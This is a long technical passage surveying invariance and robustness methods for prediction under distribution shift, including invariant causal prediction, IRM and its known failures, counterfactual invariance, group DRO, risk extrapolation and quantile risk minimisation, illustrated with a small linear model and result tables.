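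For example, in the model with the scan X3, which no intervention affects, suppose that among the sets that predict well, the test accepts only {X1, X3} and, by mistake, {X1, X2}. Both have a training risk of 0.5, so a rule that must pick one chooses by chance. If it picks {X1, X2} and the reading X2 then shifts by 3, the risk is 2.75. The average of the two predictors, X1/2 + X2/4 + X3/4, has a risk of 0.94 after the same shift. The correct set alone would have kept the risk at 0.5, so averaging only limits the damage. If X2 never shifted in training, the test makes no mistake when it accepts a set containing X2, and averaging offers no protection.

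Pfister and colleagues simulated 1,000 random linear models with eleven variables, one of them the target, and interventions on four of the others. The shifts were at most 1 in training and at most 10 in testing. In the 458 models where some useful covariates were unsafe, only stabilised regression and instrumental variables predicted reliably, and stabilised regression had the lower error. Anchor regression was unreliable because cross-validation had set its γ for the weaker training shifts. The interventions acted on the same variables in training and testing, which favours methods that look for invariance.

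### Why the search is hard

The number of sets to test doubles with every additional covariate, and Pfister and colleagues consider a full search infeasible beyond about 15 covariates. Peters and colleagues suggest some shortcuts. ICP can stop as soon as the accepted sets have no covariate in common, because the output is then empty regardless of the remaining test results. An analyst who assumes that Y has at most s parents can ignore larger sets. A preliminary regression can also discard irrelevant covariates. If it keeps all the parents with probability at least 1 − α, the guarantee for the output becomes 1 − 2α.

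No polynomial-time algorithm can find invariant predictors in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt but nobody has ruled out. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove that the problem is NP-hard even with two environments, linear predictors and exactly known covariances. The problem is to decide whether any set of covariates has the same regression coefficients in both environments, with at least one coefficient nonzero.

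The proof encodes a logic puzzle, 3SAT, as a regression problem. Each clause of the puzzle requires at least one of three statements about true-or-false variables to hold. Seven of the eight combinations of true and false for the three statements satisfy the clause, and Gu and colleagues create a covariate for each of the seven. They then add one extra covariate for the whole puzzle. In one environment, the covariates are uncorrelated and every coefficient equals 1, whichever covariates the regression includes. The coefficients are the same in the other environment only if the regression includes the extra covariate and exactly one covariate per clause, and no two of these contradict each other. Such a set gives a solution to the puzzle. A fast test for non-trivial invariant sets would therefore solve 3SAT quickly, along with every other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

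The problem stays hard even when at most one non-trivial invariant set exists, so the difficulty does not come from choosing between many invariant sets. Checking small sets first does not help in the worst case either, because we cannot infer from the results whether a larger invariant set exists.

Even approximating an invariant predictor is hard in the worst case. With d covariates, finding a predictor whose mean squared distance from some non-trivial invariant predictor is below 1/(20d), relative to the mean square of Y, is just as hard as finding a non-trivial invariant predictor exactly. A refined construction replaces 1/(20d) with d raised to the power −ε, for any fixed ε > 0, which falls very slowly as d grows when ε is small. These results already assume exact covariances, so collecting more data does not remove the error. In sparse regression, finding the best small set of covariates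 is also hard, but a fast method, the lasso, still predicts reasonably well and improves with more data.

This worst-case result does not make a search over ten covariates slow, and it does not apply to methods, such as anchor regression, that assume more about how the environments differ.

### A penalty for covariates that predict inconsistently

Gu and colleagues also propose an estimator that is fast under extra conditions. It minimises half the average risk over the training environments plus

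γ Σⱼ wⱼ|bⱼ|,

where bⱼ is the coefficient of covariate j, scaled to have mean square 1. To compute wⱼ, the method considers every set of at most k covariates that contains covariate j and measures how much the best linear prediction from that set varies between environments. The smallest of these values is wⱼ. A covariate that belongs to some small invariant set therefore incurs no penalty.

Suppose half the training data come from the usual instrument and half from one that is twice as sensitive, for which X2 := 2Y + N2. With k = 1, the slope of Y on X1 is 1 in both halves, so w₁ = 0. The slope of Y on X2 is 2/3 in the first half and 4/9 in the second, so w₂ is positive. With γ = 0, the estimator is ordinary least squares and gives 0.4X1 + 0.4X2. With γ = 1.3, it gives 0.7X1 + 0.2X2, and for γ of about 2.6 or more, it gives X1. Intermediate values of γ can therefore give predictors between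 the all-features predictor and the causal one, as in anchor regression.

For large γ, the estimator recovers the invariant predictor under two conditions. The environments must differ enough that adding any covariate with unstable information about Y changes the regression coefficients, and each covariate in the invariant set must also belong to an invariant set of at most k covariates. For k = 1, the second condition holds if the parents of Y are uncorrelated in every environment. It can fail if Y has two parents whose correlation differs between hospitals, because the slope from regressing Y on either parent alone then changes, although the pair is invariant. Setting k = 2 solves that case but requires more computation, because the number of sets to check grows roughly like d^k. Under these conditions, and with well-behaved data, the estimation error shrinks roughly like the square root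 of d(k log d + log n)/n for n observations per environment.

### Environments made from one dataset

All these methods need differences between environments, or at least a variable to split the data by. Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments*, create environments by reweighting a single dataset. They assume Y := g₀(X) + ε, where the noise ε is independent of the causal prediction g₀(X). The expected squared error of g₀ is then the same whatever value it predicts.

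To check a candidate predictor g, one can compute its risk among only the patients whose predicted severity is below some threshold. Each threshold gives a synthetic environment. In the small model, the predictor X1 has risk 1 in all of them. The risk of the predictor X1/2 varies, because its error contains X1/2 and so tends to be larger when the prediction is extreme. Yang and colleagues multiply the difference between the risk below each threshold and the overall risk by the share of patients below it, square the result, and average over thresholds to get a penalty T(g). They then minimise the ordinary risk plus λT(g).

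For every λ > 0, this sum equals a worst case over reweightings of the data by predicted value, minus a penalty for strong reweighting that falls as λ grows. The equality holds only if some weights can be negative. If all weights must be nonnegative, the sum is an upper bound. Reweighting by predicted value changes only how often each combination of covariates occurs, so the guarantee covers a form of covariate shift but not an instrument that starts to read too high. Protecting against that requires recovering g₀ itself.

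To recover g₀, Yang and colleagues let λ grow and add an orthogonality condition, which requires every predictor g with T(g) = 0 to be uncorrelated with the noise ε. For these predictors, the cross term in the earlier risk decomposition vanishes, and the risk of g is the variance of ε plus the mean squared distance between g and g₀. g₀ therefore has strictly lower risk than any other predictor with zero penalty.

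The small model violates this condition. Its noise is Gaussian, so the error of the all-features predictor, (NY − N2)/2, is independent of both covariates. This predictor has zero penalty and a risk of 0.5, so the method returns (X1 + X2)/2 for every λ. Yang and colleagues note that the same happens for any jointly Gaussian data in which the least-squares predictor differs from the causal function and is in the class of predictors considered.

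Whether noise of another shape helps depends on the shape. If NY is +1 or −1 with equal probability, the penalty rules out (X1 + X2)/2. However, the predictor 0.4(X1 + X2) has an expected squared error of 0.56 at every value it predicts, lower than the causal predictor's 1, so the method still relies on the laboratory reading. If NY is instead an exponential variable shifted to have mean 0, X1 is the only non-constant linear predictor with zero penalty, and the method finds it.

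Yang and colleagues provide a test of whether a given predictor's squared error is constant along its predictions. But we cannot tell from a single distribution whether the orthogonality condition holds, because the condition involves ε, which depends on the unknown causal function. For example, the small model has the same training distribution as the earlier model in which X2 is a cause of Y and the causal function is (X1 + X2)/2, so the method gives the same answer for both. That answer is correct in the earlier model, where ε is independent of both covariates and the condition therefore holds, but wrong in the small model, where the condition fails.

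## Can invariance be learned together with the features?

The methods so far start from a list of covariates and decide which to use, or how heavily to weight them. That suits exposures and laboratory readings, but not photographs. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, give the example of a classifier for cows and camels. Most of the training pictures show cows on green pasture or camels in the desert, so the classifier learns to label green landscapes as cows and fails on a cow on a beach. Like the laboratory reading, the background is informative but unreliable, but no single covariate records it. A given pixel shows grass in one picture and part of a cow in the next, so no subset of the pixels keeps the animal and leaves out the background.

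Raw images and text do not provide suitable variables for a search for invariant sets. In an image, the causal relations hold between the objects in front of the camera, not between the pixels. In a film review, the word "hilarious" reflects both the reviewer's opinion and the film's genre, so a predictor that drops the word loses information about both. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, tries to learn suitable variables from the raw data and make them invariant at the same time.

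### One classifier for every environment

A representation Φ is a function that computes features from the raw input, such as all the layers of a neural network except the last. A classifier w turns the features into a prediction w(Φ(X)). Arjovsky and colleagues require a single w to have the lowest risk achievable with Φ in every training environment. With the usual losses, the best w is the mean of Y given the features, so for any feature value that occurs in more than one environment, this mean must be the same in each of them. If 80% of the cows stand on grass in one country and 90% in another, a green background implies a different probability of a cow in each, so a representation that keeps only the background fails the requirement.

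A representation that maps every picture to the same value can pass, so the method looks for the lowest total risk among those that do:

min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rₑ(w∘Φ), where w also minimises Rₑ(w′∘Φ) over all w′ in every training environment e.

This is a bilevel problem, because each constraint contains a minimisation of its own.

The constraint is weaker than the one in invariant causal prediction, since only the mean of Y has to agree. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with the equations of the small model, except that N1 and NY both have variance 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The mean of Y given X1 is X1 in both environments, but invariant causal prediction would reject {X1} because the variance of the residual differs. Least squares on the pooled data gives X1/16 + 15X2/16, which puts almost all the weight on X2, the effect of Y.

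### A penalty on the gradient

Solving the bilevel problem directly is impractical for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraints with a penalty. They first consider the distance between w and the best classifier in each environment. This works badly because a representation can shrink an unreliable feature almost to nothing while the best classifier enlarges its coefficient to compensate. They therefore penalise the slope of the risk instead. They also fix w at 1 and let Φ output the prediction itself, since otherwise shrinking Φ and enlarging w would reduce the penalty without changing any prediction. The practical version, IRMv1, minimises

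Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ(dRₑ(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative is zero when multiplying all predictions by a common factor close to 1 would not reduce the risk. For squared error, this means E[Φ²] = E[ΦY].

In the example with changing variances, write σ² for the variance of N1 and NY. For Φ = aX1 + bX2, the difference E[ΦY] − E[Φ²] is

σ²[(a + b)(1 − a − b) + b(1 − b)] − b².

This can be zero at both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. That leaves two predictors, 0 and X1. X1 has the lower risk, so two environments are enough here to find the causal predictor.

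Arjovsky and colleagues also prove a general theorem for linear representations, which covers data where the causes are observed only as part of a linear mixture. Suppose Φ has rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent combinations of the d observed variables. A predictor that is invariant across more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different environments is then invariant across all the environments considered. With d = 20 and r = 10, this requires more than 12 environments. They had no such theorem for nonlinear representations, which the method was developed for.

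### Coloured MNIST

The best-known test of the method uses MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9, and flip it with probability 0.25 to get the final label. They then colour the image red or green. The colour agrees with the final label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% in the test environment. A predictor that uses only the digit can be right at most 75% of the time, whereas one that uses only colour is right 85% of the time on average in training and 10% in testing.

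| Predictor | Training accuracy (%) | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRMv1 | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |
| Ideal predictor from the digit | 75 | 75 |

With ordinary training, the model learned mostly the colour. IRMv1 came within about eight points of the ideal on a test environment far outside the training range.

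However, this comparison favours IRMv1 because Arjovsky and colleagues chose its settings using accuracy in the test environment but chose those for ordinary training arbitrarily, as Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) point out in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*. When Kamath and colleagues drew the settings of both methods at random and used squared error, IRMv1 still clearly had the lower test loss. But nobody had a principled way to choose λ without test data, and the model chosen by its performance on the training environments did notably worse in testing than always predicting 0.

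### When the penalty misses the invariant predictor

The derivative condition is easier to satisfy than the original constraint. In the anchor regression example, one instrument reads 1 too high and the other 1 too low, and pooled least squares gives the predictor Φ = 2X1/3 + X2/3. E[Φ²] and E[ΦY] are both 4/3 with either instrument, so the penalty is zero and IRMv1 returns this predictor for every λ. But its predictions are on average 1/3 too high with one instrument and 1/3 too low with the other. The penalty would be positive if the classifier could add a constant as well as multiply.

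Kamath and colleagues found a failure that an added constant does not fix. They reduce Coloured MNIST to two bits. The label Y is 1 or −1 with equal probability. The digit X1 differs from Y with probability 0.1 and the colour X2 with probability β, which is 0.2 in one training environment and 0.25 in the other. The invariant predictor is 0.8X1. Now consider predictors that give p when both bits are 1, q when the digit is 1 and the colour −1, and the opposite values when both bits change sign. The condition E[Φ²] = E[ΦY] becomes

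p²(0.9 − 0.8β) + q²(0.1 + 0.8β) = p(0.9 − β) + q(β − 0.1).

Both sides are linear in β, so if they are equal in two environments, they are equal in all of them, and further environments add no constraint. Two of the four solutions are the predictors we would expect, p = q = 0 and p = q = 0.8. The other two satisfy p + q = 1.25, and one of them, with p ≈ 0.96 and q ≈ 0.29, has a lower training risk than 0.8X1, so the method selects it when given unlimited data and a large λ.

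| Predictor | Risk at β = 0.2 | Risk at β = 0.25 | Risk at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (p ≈ 0.94, q ≈ 0.45) | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Invariant predictor (p = q = 0.8) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| IRMv1 as λ → ∞ (p ≈ 0.96, q ≈ 0.29) | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.76 |

(Kamath and colleagues halve the squared error and print 0.28 for ordinary training at β = 0.9, but their predictor implies 0.30.)

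Increasing λ makes the predictor rely on the colour more. In training, its predictions are slightly too high when the bits agree and too low when they disagree, and the two errors cancel in the derivative. At β = 0.9 the errors are much larger. When both bits are 1, the prediction is 0.96 but the true mean of Y is 0. All three predictors still have the same sign as the digit, so the errors affect the confidence of the predictions but not the accuracy of the labels.

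Kamath and colleagues trained neural networks on images coloured in these proportions and found that IRMv1 and ordinary training had about the same test loss. The theory predicted that IRMv1 would do worse, and the predicted difference became clearer when the network processed digit and colour separately.

Finite data cause another problem, because sampling noise makes every relation differ slightly between environments. Kamath and colleagues took three environments where the exact constraint yields the right predictor and changed the flip probabilities by at most 0.005, after which only the predictor 0 met the constraint. A finite λ tolerates such differences, but λ should grow with the sample size at a suitable rate.

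### Too few environments, or too many dimensions

In Kamath and colleagues' example, the original constraint would have worked with an unrestricted classifier. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) studies cases where a linear classifier is the right kind and the method can still fail. In the paper's model, a label of 1 or −1 determines the means of two groups of Gaussian features, called invariant and environmental. The invariant features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the means of the environmental features differ between environments. The observed data are a function of both groups.

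If that function is linear, they prove that the method recovers the best invariant predictor only if there are more training environments than environmental features. To see why, suppose pictures have two background features, greenness and brightness, each with noise variance 1. For cows, their means are 2 and 1 in one country and 1 and 2 in another. For camels, the means are negated. Neither feature is stable alone, but their sum has mean 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both countries, so the best classifier based on the sum is the same in both and satisfies the constraint.

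A classifier can even use the sum instead of the animal's shape. If shape is a feature with means 1 and −1 and noise variance 1, a classifier based on shape is right 84% of the time, and one based on the sum is right 98% of the time. In a third country where the two background features have means −2 and −1 for cows, the classifier based on the sum is right only 2% of the time. Training on all three countries would rule out the sum, since no weighted sum of the two background features relates to the label in the same way in all three. With hundreds of background features, however, this would require hundreds of such countries.

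For nonlinear representations, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor whose penalty is almost zero. They draw a ball around the mean of each class's environmental features in each training environment, making the balls large enough to contain nearly all the data. Inside the balls, the predictor uses only the invariant features. Outside them, it uses all the features, as a predictor from ordinary training would. So few examples fall outside the balls that they add almost nothing to the penalty. With 200 environmental features and balls whose radius is √2 times the typical distance of a point from its mean, at most about one example in 70 billion falls outside.

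In a new environment whose means are far enough from all the training means, nearly all the data fall outside the balls, so on almost every input the predictor behaves like one from ordinary training. If the relation between background and label also reverses strongly enough, the predictor is wrong about 97% of the time or more. The theorem proves that such a predictor exists, but not that training a neural network would find it. Its existence still means that a small penalty on the training data, even with a very large sample, is no evidence of invariance elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues extend the argument to several alternatives, including risk extrapolation, which penalises differences in risk between environments.

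### What the repairs assume

Kamath and colleagues show that in the two-bit example, any two different environments are enough to remove the false solutions if the classifier is unrestricted. They also prove a general version for inputs and labels with finitely many values. This version requires the probabilities to be analytic functions of the parameters that distinguish environments, so their behaviour over any small range determines their behaviour everywhere. Continuity alone is not enough, because the relation could start to change just outside the training range. The result does not show how to train a network under the unrestricted constraint.

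For finite samples, Kartik Ahuja and co-authors required the constraint to hold only approximately in a 2021 paper, and bounded the amount of data needed. They argued that invariant risk minimisation can beat ordinary training only if the environments' supports overlap substantially. Without overlap, a representation can encode which environment an input came from, so the model can fit each environment separately.

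In *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, Wang, He and Cui (2026) distinguish penalties that remove a feature at a finite strength from those that only shrink it, using a model in which a feature's coefficient is the product of two trained parameters. Suppose a shortcut and a stable feature each have covariance 1 with the target and are equally predictive, but the shortcut is ten times as sensitive to the environment. With a weight decay of 0.1 and the other constants set to 1, the first kind of penalty removes the shortcut at strength 9.9 and the stable feature at 99, so any strength between the two removes only the shortcut. At strength 9.9, the second kind reduces the shortcut's coefficient from 0.9 to 0.08. The first kind would make the penalty strength λ much easier to choose if one knew each feature's sensitivity, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that finitely many training environments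 do not determine these sensitivities without further assumptions.

Some recent methods drop parts of the original set-up. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (Qiu, Zou and colleagues, 2025) does without environment labels, which are expensive to obtain for data such as molecules. Its method looks for the part of a molecule whose distribution shifts least, and assumes that this part alone determines the label and stays within the training support. In the small model, that rule would choose the wrong variable whenever exposure varies more between hospitals than the instruments do. *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2026) allows the environment to affect the target directly. Its method models that effect and averages over it, aiming for good average performance in new environments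 instead of a worst-case guarantee. The paper reports better results than invariant methods when the environment has such a direct effect.

### Which independence to enforce

The method in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) needs only one training environment, but the data must include the nuisance variable Z, which should not affect predictions. A predictor is counterfactually invariant if its prediction would have been the same under any other value of Z. For example, replacing "Adam Sandler" with "Hugh Grant" in a film review suggests a romance instead of a comedy, but it should not change the predicted rating.

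Nobody observes the same review under two genres, so Veitch and colleagues derive conditions that we can test with ordinary data. If the label causes the text, as when a reviewer writes to explain a rating, the prediction must be independent of Z given the label. If the text causes the label, as when readers vote on whether a review was helpful, and Z and the label share a common cause, the prediction must be independent of Z without conditioning on the label.

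Enforcing the wrong independence condition can make a predictor depend on the genre. Suppose the rating Y and the genre Z have variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and the text reveals both Z and the reviewer's tone, V := Y + N. The predictor should use V alone. V is independent of Z given Y, but not outright, because some genres have better films. The only linear predictors that are independent of Z outright are multiples of V − 0.5Z, and these change whenever the genre does.

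For helpfulness votes, let Y := V + U, where V is the amount of detail in the review and U is an unobserved influence that has correlation 0.5 with the sentiment Z. All three have variance 1, and V is independent of U and Z. Again the predictor should use V alone, which is unconditionally independent of Z. Among reviews with the same Y, however, more detail goes with a lower U and therefore with less positive sentiment. Requiring the predictor to be independent of Z given Y therefore leads to multiples of V + 0.29Z.

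If the association between Z and the label comes from sample selection, independence given the label can be the right condition even when the text causes the label. An analyst therefore has to know the source of the association as well as the causal direction, and the direction is not always clear. In a dialogue at the end of Arjovsky and colleagues' paper, two students disagree about the causal direction for handwritten digits. One cites the view that the writer's intention causes the pixels, and the other replies that annotators read the pixels and produce the label.

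Veitch and colleagues' guarantee covers changes in the non-causal association between Z and the label, with the overall frequency of each label fixed. Under conditions on the causal structure, the counterfactually invariant predictor that performs best in training remains the best such predictor after these changes. It is minimax among all predictors if the features that Z influences also carry no further information about the label and every value of Z occurs with more than one label. Otherwise it can discard useful information. For example, an enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more helpful review, but the invariant predictor ignores length in every environment.

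They tested both penalties on BERT, a pretrained language model, using product reviews. In one experiment they altered the words "the" and "a" to carry an artificial nuisance. The label caused the text, so independence given the label was the right condition. Changing the nuisance flipped 1.4% of predictions under the penalty for that condition and at least 2.8% under the other penalty, which also reduced accuracy. In another experiment, the model predicted the product category from real reviews, with sentiment as the nuisance. The wrong penalty made its predictions more sensitive to swapped adjectives than no penalty did, as in the film example.

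Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to choose the condition from data. They use environments instead of a recorded nuisance and measure violations of three conditions: features independent of the environment, features independent of the environment given the label, and label independent of the environment given the features. Training puts most weight on the condition that a predictive representation can satisfy best. They assume that one of three causal structures is correct and that the environments differ enough to tell them apart. They report recovering the structure on synthetic data and outperforming methods with a fixed condition on Coloured MNIST. However, the original Coloured MNIST is a weak test of whether the method chooses the right condition, because the shape of the digit satisfies all three.

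### Clinical notes from different sources

In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) test such methods on provenance shift, where the relation between a document's source and its label changes after training. For example, a hospital might first contribute notes mainly from patients with suspected drug abuse and later switch to ordinary records. A model that recognises the hospital's style would then predict drug abuse too often. The condition they derive is independence from the source given the label.

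In the training data, the positive label was four times as common in one source as in the other, and in the test data this was reversed. Accuracy was measured in the worst group, where a group is a combination of source and label. Downsampling means discarding training examples until source and label are unrelated.

| Method | Drug abuse | Mortality | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
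| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| CDANN | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.65 |

CDANN trains features so that an adversary who knows the label cannot tell which source an example came from. This targets the derived condition directly, but CDANN did no better than ordinary training on average. The gains from IRM are smaller than the variation between training runs. Discarding data worked better than any of the invariance penalties.

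Downsampling still requires knowing the causal direction. In the film example, once ratings and genres are unrelated, the best predictor uses only V. In the helpfulness example, making Y and Z unrelated causes ordinary regression to learn a multiple of V + 0.29Z, the same mistake that the wrong penalty produces. Tan and colleagues likewise note that when the text causes the label, a hidden common cause of source and label calls for outright independence. Their tests cover only two sources, two labels and one direction of shift. With many rare sources, downsampling would leave little data.

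### Pretrained models

After pretraining on very large datasets, a model may have the useful features before anyone applies an invariance penalty. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2024) scores test images by how well pretraining aligned them with their labels, and finds that this score predicts accuracy in new environments well. CLIPood, a method for fine-tuning a model pretrained on images and captions, reached 84.7% on well-aligned images and 57.1% on the others. On the poorly aligned images, methods designed for new environments still outperformed ordinary training by up to 10%. A high average accuracy can therefore reflect what pretraining covered more than any invariance learned afterwards.

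There is less evidence for models that generate text. Cheng et al. (2026) observe in *Invariant Gradient Alignment for Robust Reasoning Distillation* that earlier methods were designed mainly for classifying images or tabular data, and that nobody had adapted them to fine-tuning language models to generate text. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026) treats each category of reasoning error as an environment to explain why training on varied wrong answers helps language models with unfamiliar problems. This explanation is an interpretation of the result, since the training did not enforce the invariance constraint.

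## What does minimising the worst training loss guarantee without a causal model?

Invariant risk minimisation adds a condition to the average training loss. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) drops invariance and directly trains the predictor to have a small worst-case loss, so it needs no causal graph or invariance tests. It still needs a set of distributions over which to take the worst case, and without causal assumptions that set has to come from the training data.

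### A ball around the training distribution

The traditional set is a ball of radius ρ around the training distribution. A common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(q/p) under the new distribution, where q is the new density and p the training density.

In the small model, this method returns the all-features predictor, (X1 + X2)/2, for every ρ. The error of this predictor is Gaussian and independent of both covariates. The most harmful distribution in the ball multiplies the variance of the error by a factor r > 1, where r − 1 − ln r = 2ρ, and leaves the error independent of the covariates. Under that distribution (X1 + X2)/2 is still the mean of Y given the covariates, so every other function has at least as high a risk there. A doctor who chooses a larger ball gets the same predictor with a weaker guarantee.

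Shifting X2 by c produces a divergence of c²/2, so a ball that contains a shift of 3 needs a radius of 4.5. The factor r is then about 12.5, and the worst-case risks are 6.3 for the all-features predictor and 12.5 for the causal one. Under the shift alone, the risks are 2.75 for the all-features predictor and 1 for the causal one. The causal predictor has the higher worst-case risk because the ball also contains changes to the equation for Y. For example, changing the equation to Y := X1 + NY + 3 produces the same divergence and raises the causal predictor's risk to 10.

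Some interventions lie outside every divergence ball, however large its radius. If the laboratory reports 0 for everybody, the divergence is infinite, because a reading of exactly 0 has probability zero under the training distribution. The causal predictor's risk remains 1. Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the data would have to move, stays finite. But a Wasserstein ball also allows Y to change by as much as X2.

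Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, note that very small balls around the training distribution act as ordinary regularisation, while large ones can make the predictor too pessimistic. They use a set of distributions that allows larger shifts, but far fewer kinds of shift.

### The worst of several known groups

Group DRO divides the training data into known groups and minimises the largest expected loss in any group. The expected loss on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of the groups' expected losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The guarantee therefore covers every mixture of the training groups, but no other distribution.

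Suppose one hospital's data follow the small model, and the instrument in a second hospital adds a further random error with mean 0 and variance 1. The predictor X1 + w(X2 − X1) has risk (1 − w)² + w² in the first hospital and (1 − w)² + 2w² in the second. The second risk is never smaller than the first, so group DRO minimises it, which gives w = 1/3. The risk is then at most 0.67 for any mixture of patients from the two hospitals. If the instrument in a third hospital adds an error with variance 9, the risk there is 1.56, higher than the causal predictor's risk of 1.

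The choice of groups determines how much the guarantee covers. If the groups are the two training environments of Coloured MNIST, colour agrees with the label in 80% to 90% of images in any mixture of them, but in only 10% of images in the test environment. Krueger and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, report a test accuracy of 22.3% for group DRO with these groups, only about five points above ordinary training. If the groups are instead the four combinations of label and colour, the test environment is a mixture of them, because it contains the same four kinds of image in different proportions. But someone then has to know in advance that colour is unreliable and record it for every image.

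Sagawa and colleagues formed their groups in this second way. For their Waterbirds dataset, they pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto water or land backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. They also predicted hair colour in celebrity photographs (CelebA), where gender is the misleading attribute, and whether one sentence contradicts another (MultiNLI), where words such as "never" are misleading. The table gives the test accuracy in the worst group.

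| Dataset and regularisation | Ordinary training (%) | Group DRO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, standard | 60.0 | 76.9 |
| Waterbirds, strong penalty on weights | 21.3 | 84.6 |
| CelebA, standard | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| CelebA, strong penalty on weights | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| MultiNLI, standard | 65.7 | 66.4 |
| MultiNLI, training stopped early | 66.0 | 77.7 |

With standard regularisation, the networks fitted almost every training example, so the loss was close to zero in every group and minimising the largest one changed little. The guarantee concerns the expected loss in each group, which can be high even when the training loss is near zero, because a network can memorise 56 images of waterbirds on land without learning to recognise others. Sagawa and colleagues also added C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the size of the group and C is a constant, so that training gave more weight to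 small groups. This raised the worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

Sampling every group equally often is a simpler method that uses the same group labels. In a wider search over settings, it reached 88.0% on Waterbirds and group DRO reached 91.4%, so most of the gain there seems to come from knowing the groups. On MultiNLI, equal sampling reached only 64.8%, slightly less than ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%.

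### Negative weights and equal risks

Krueger and colleagues enlarge the set of mixtures by allowing negative weights, as long as the weights add up to 1 and none falls below a chosen limit. In the example with two hospitals, a weight of 2 on the noisier hospital and −1 on the other gives

2[(1 − w)² + 2w²] − [(1 − w)² + w²] = (1 − w)² + 3w².

This is the risk in a hospital whose instrument adds an error with variance 2, more than in either training hospital. In general, weights of 1 + k and −k protect against a variance of up to 1 + k and give w = 1/(3 + k). DRIG, which extends anchor regression to changes in variance, gives the same predictor when γ = 1 + k.

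A combination with negative weights may not be a probability distribution. At k = 9, it gives some readings a negative probability. This is not a problem here for linear predictors and squared error, because the risk depends only on variances and correlations, which match those of a hospital whose instrument adds an error with variance 10. For other losses or models, there may be no real environment with the extrapolated risk.

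As the limit on negative weights goes to minus infinity, the worst case stays finite only for predictors with the same risk in every training environment. Krueger and colleagues found a second version easier to train, which minimises the sum of the training risks plus β times their variance. In the example, the two risks differ by w², so a large β pushes w towards 0 and the predictor towards using only X1.

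They prove that equal risks identify the causal predictor under three conditions. The covariates must include all parents of Y, interventions must act only on the covariates, and Y must be equally hard to predict from its parents at all values of the covariates. In linear models with Gaussian noise, fixing each covariate at three different values in separate environments is then enough. Two values may not be enough. If X2 is fixed at x in the small model, the risk of aX1 + bX2 is (1 − a)² + 1 + b²x², which is the same at x = 1 and x = −1 for every b. With a third environment at x = 2, the risks are equal only if b = 0. Invariant causal prediction, by comparison, requires the whole distribution of the errors to be the same across environments.

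With less varied training data, equal risks can select another predictor. If only X1 shifts, (X1 + X2)/2 has risk 0.5 in every environment, and the method keeps it. If the noise in Y differs between environments, the method can even reject the causal predictor. Suppose NY has variance 1 in one hospital and 4 in the other, and the instruments are identical. The risk of aX1 + bX2 is

(1 − a − b)² + (1 − b)²Var(NY) + b²,

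which is the same in both hospitals only if b = 1. The lowest risk with b = 1 is at a = 0, so the method predicts from the laboratory reading alone. This predictor has risk 1 in both hospitals, while X1 has risks of 1 and 4. If the reading later shifts by 3, the risk rises to 10. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method performs poorly when the noise varies and that invariant risk minimisation has an advantage there.

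With settings tuned on the test environment, the variance penalty reached 68.7% test accuracy on Coloured MNIST, about two points more than invariant risk minimisation. On a version of the task where the training environments determined the settings, it reached 52.1%, compared with 52.0% for ordinary training. Its clearest advantage was in variants that also changed how often each class, digit or shade occurred. Even there, when these changes were large, it beat chance in only 2% to 24% of trials in a random search over settings, while invariant risk minimisation never beat chance.

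### Low risk with probability α

Minimising the worst-case risk over all conceivable environments can be too cautious, and minimising the average risk gives little protection. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose a compromise. They assume that training and test environments are independent draws from one, possibly unknown, distribution over environments. Each predictor has a distribution of risks across these environments, and quantile risk minimisation looks for the predictor whose risk distribution has the lowest α-quantile. With α = 0.9, the risk in a new environment is at or below this quantile with probability at least 0.9. Setting α = 1 gives the worst case over all environments except those of probability zero.

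In the small model, suppose each hospital's instrument has its own constant error c, drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The risk of X1 + w(X2 − X1) rises with c², so the α-quantile of the risk is the risk at the α-quantile of c². The weight that minimises it is the earlier minimax weight 1/(2 + C), with the bound C set to the α-quantile of c².

| α | α-quantile of c² | Weight w | α-quantile of the risk |
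|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 0.9 | 2.71 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 6.63 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
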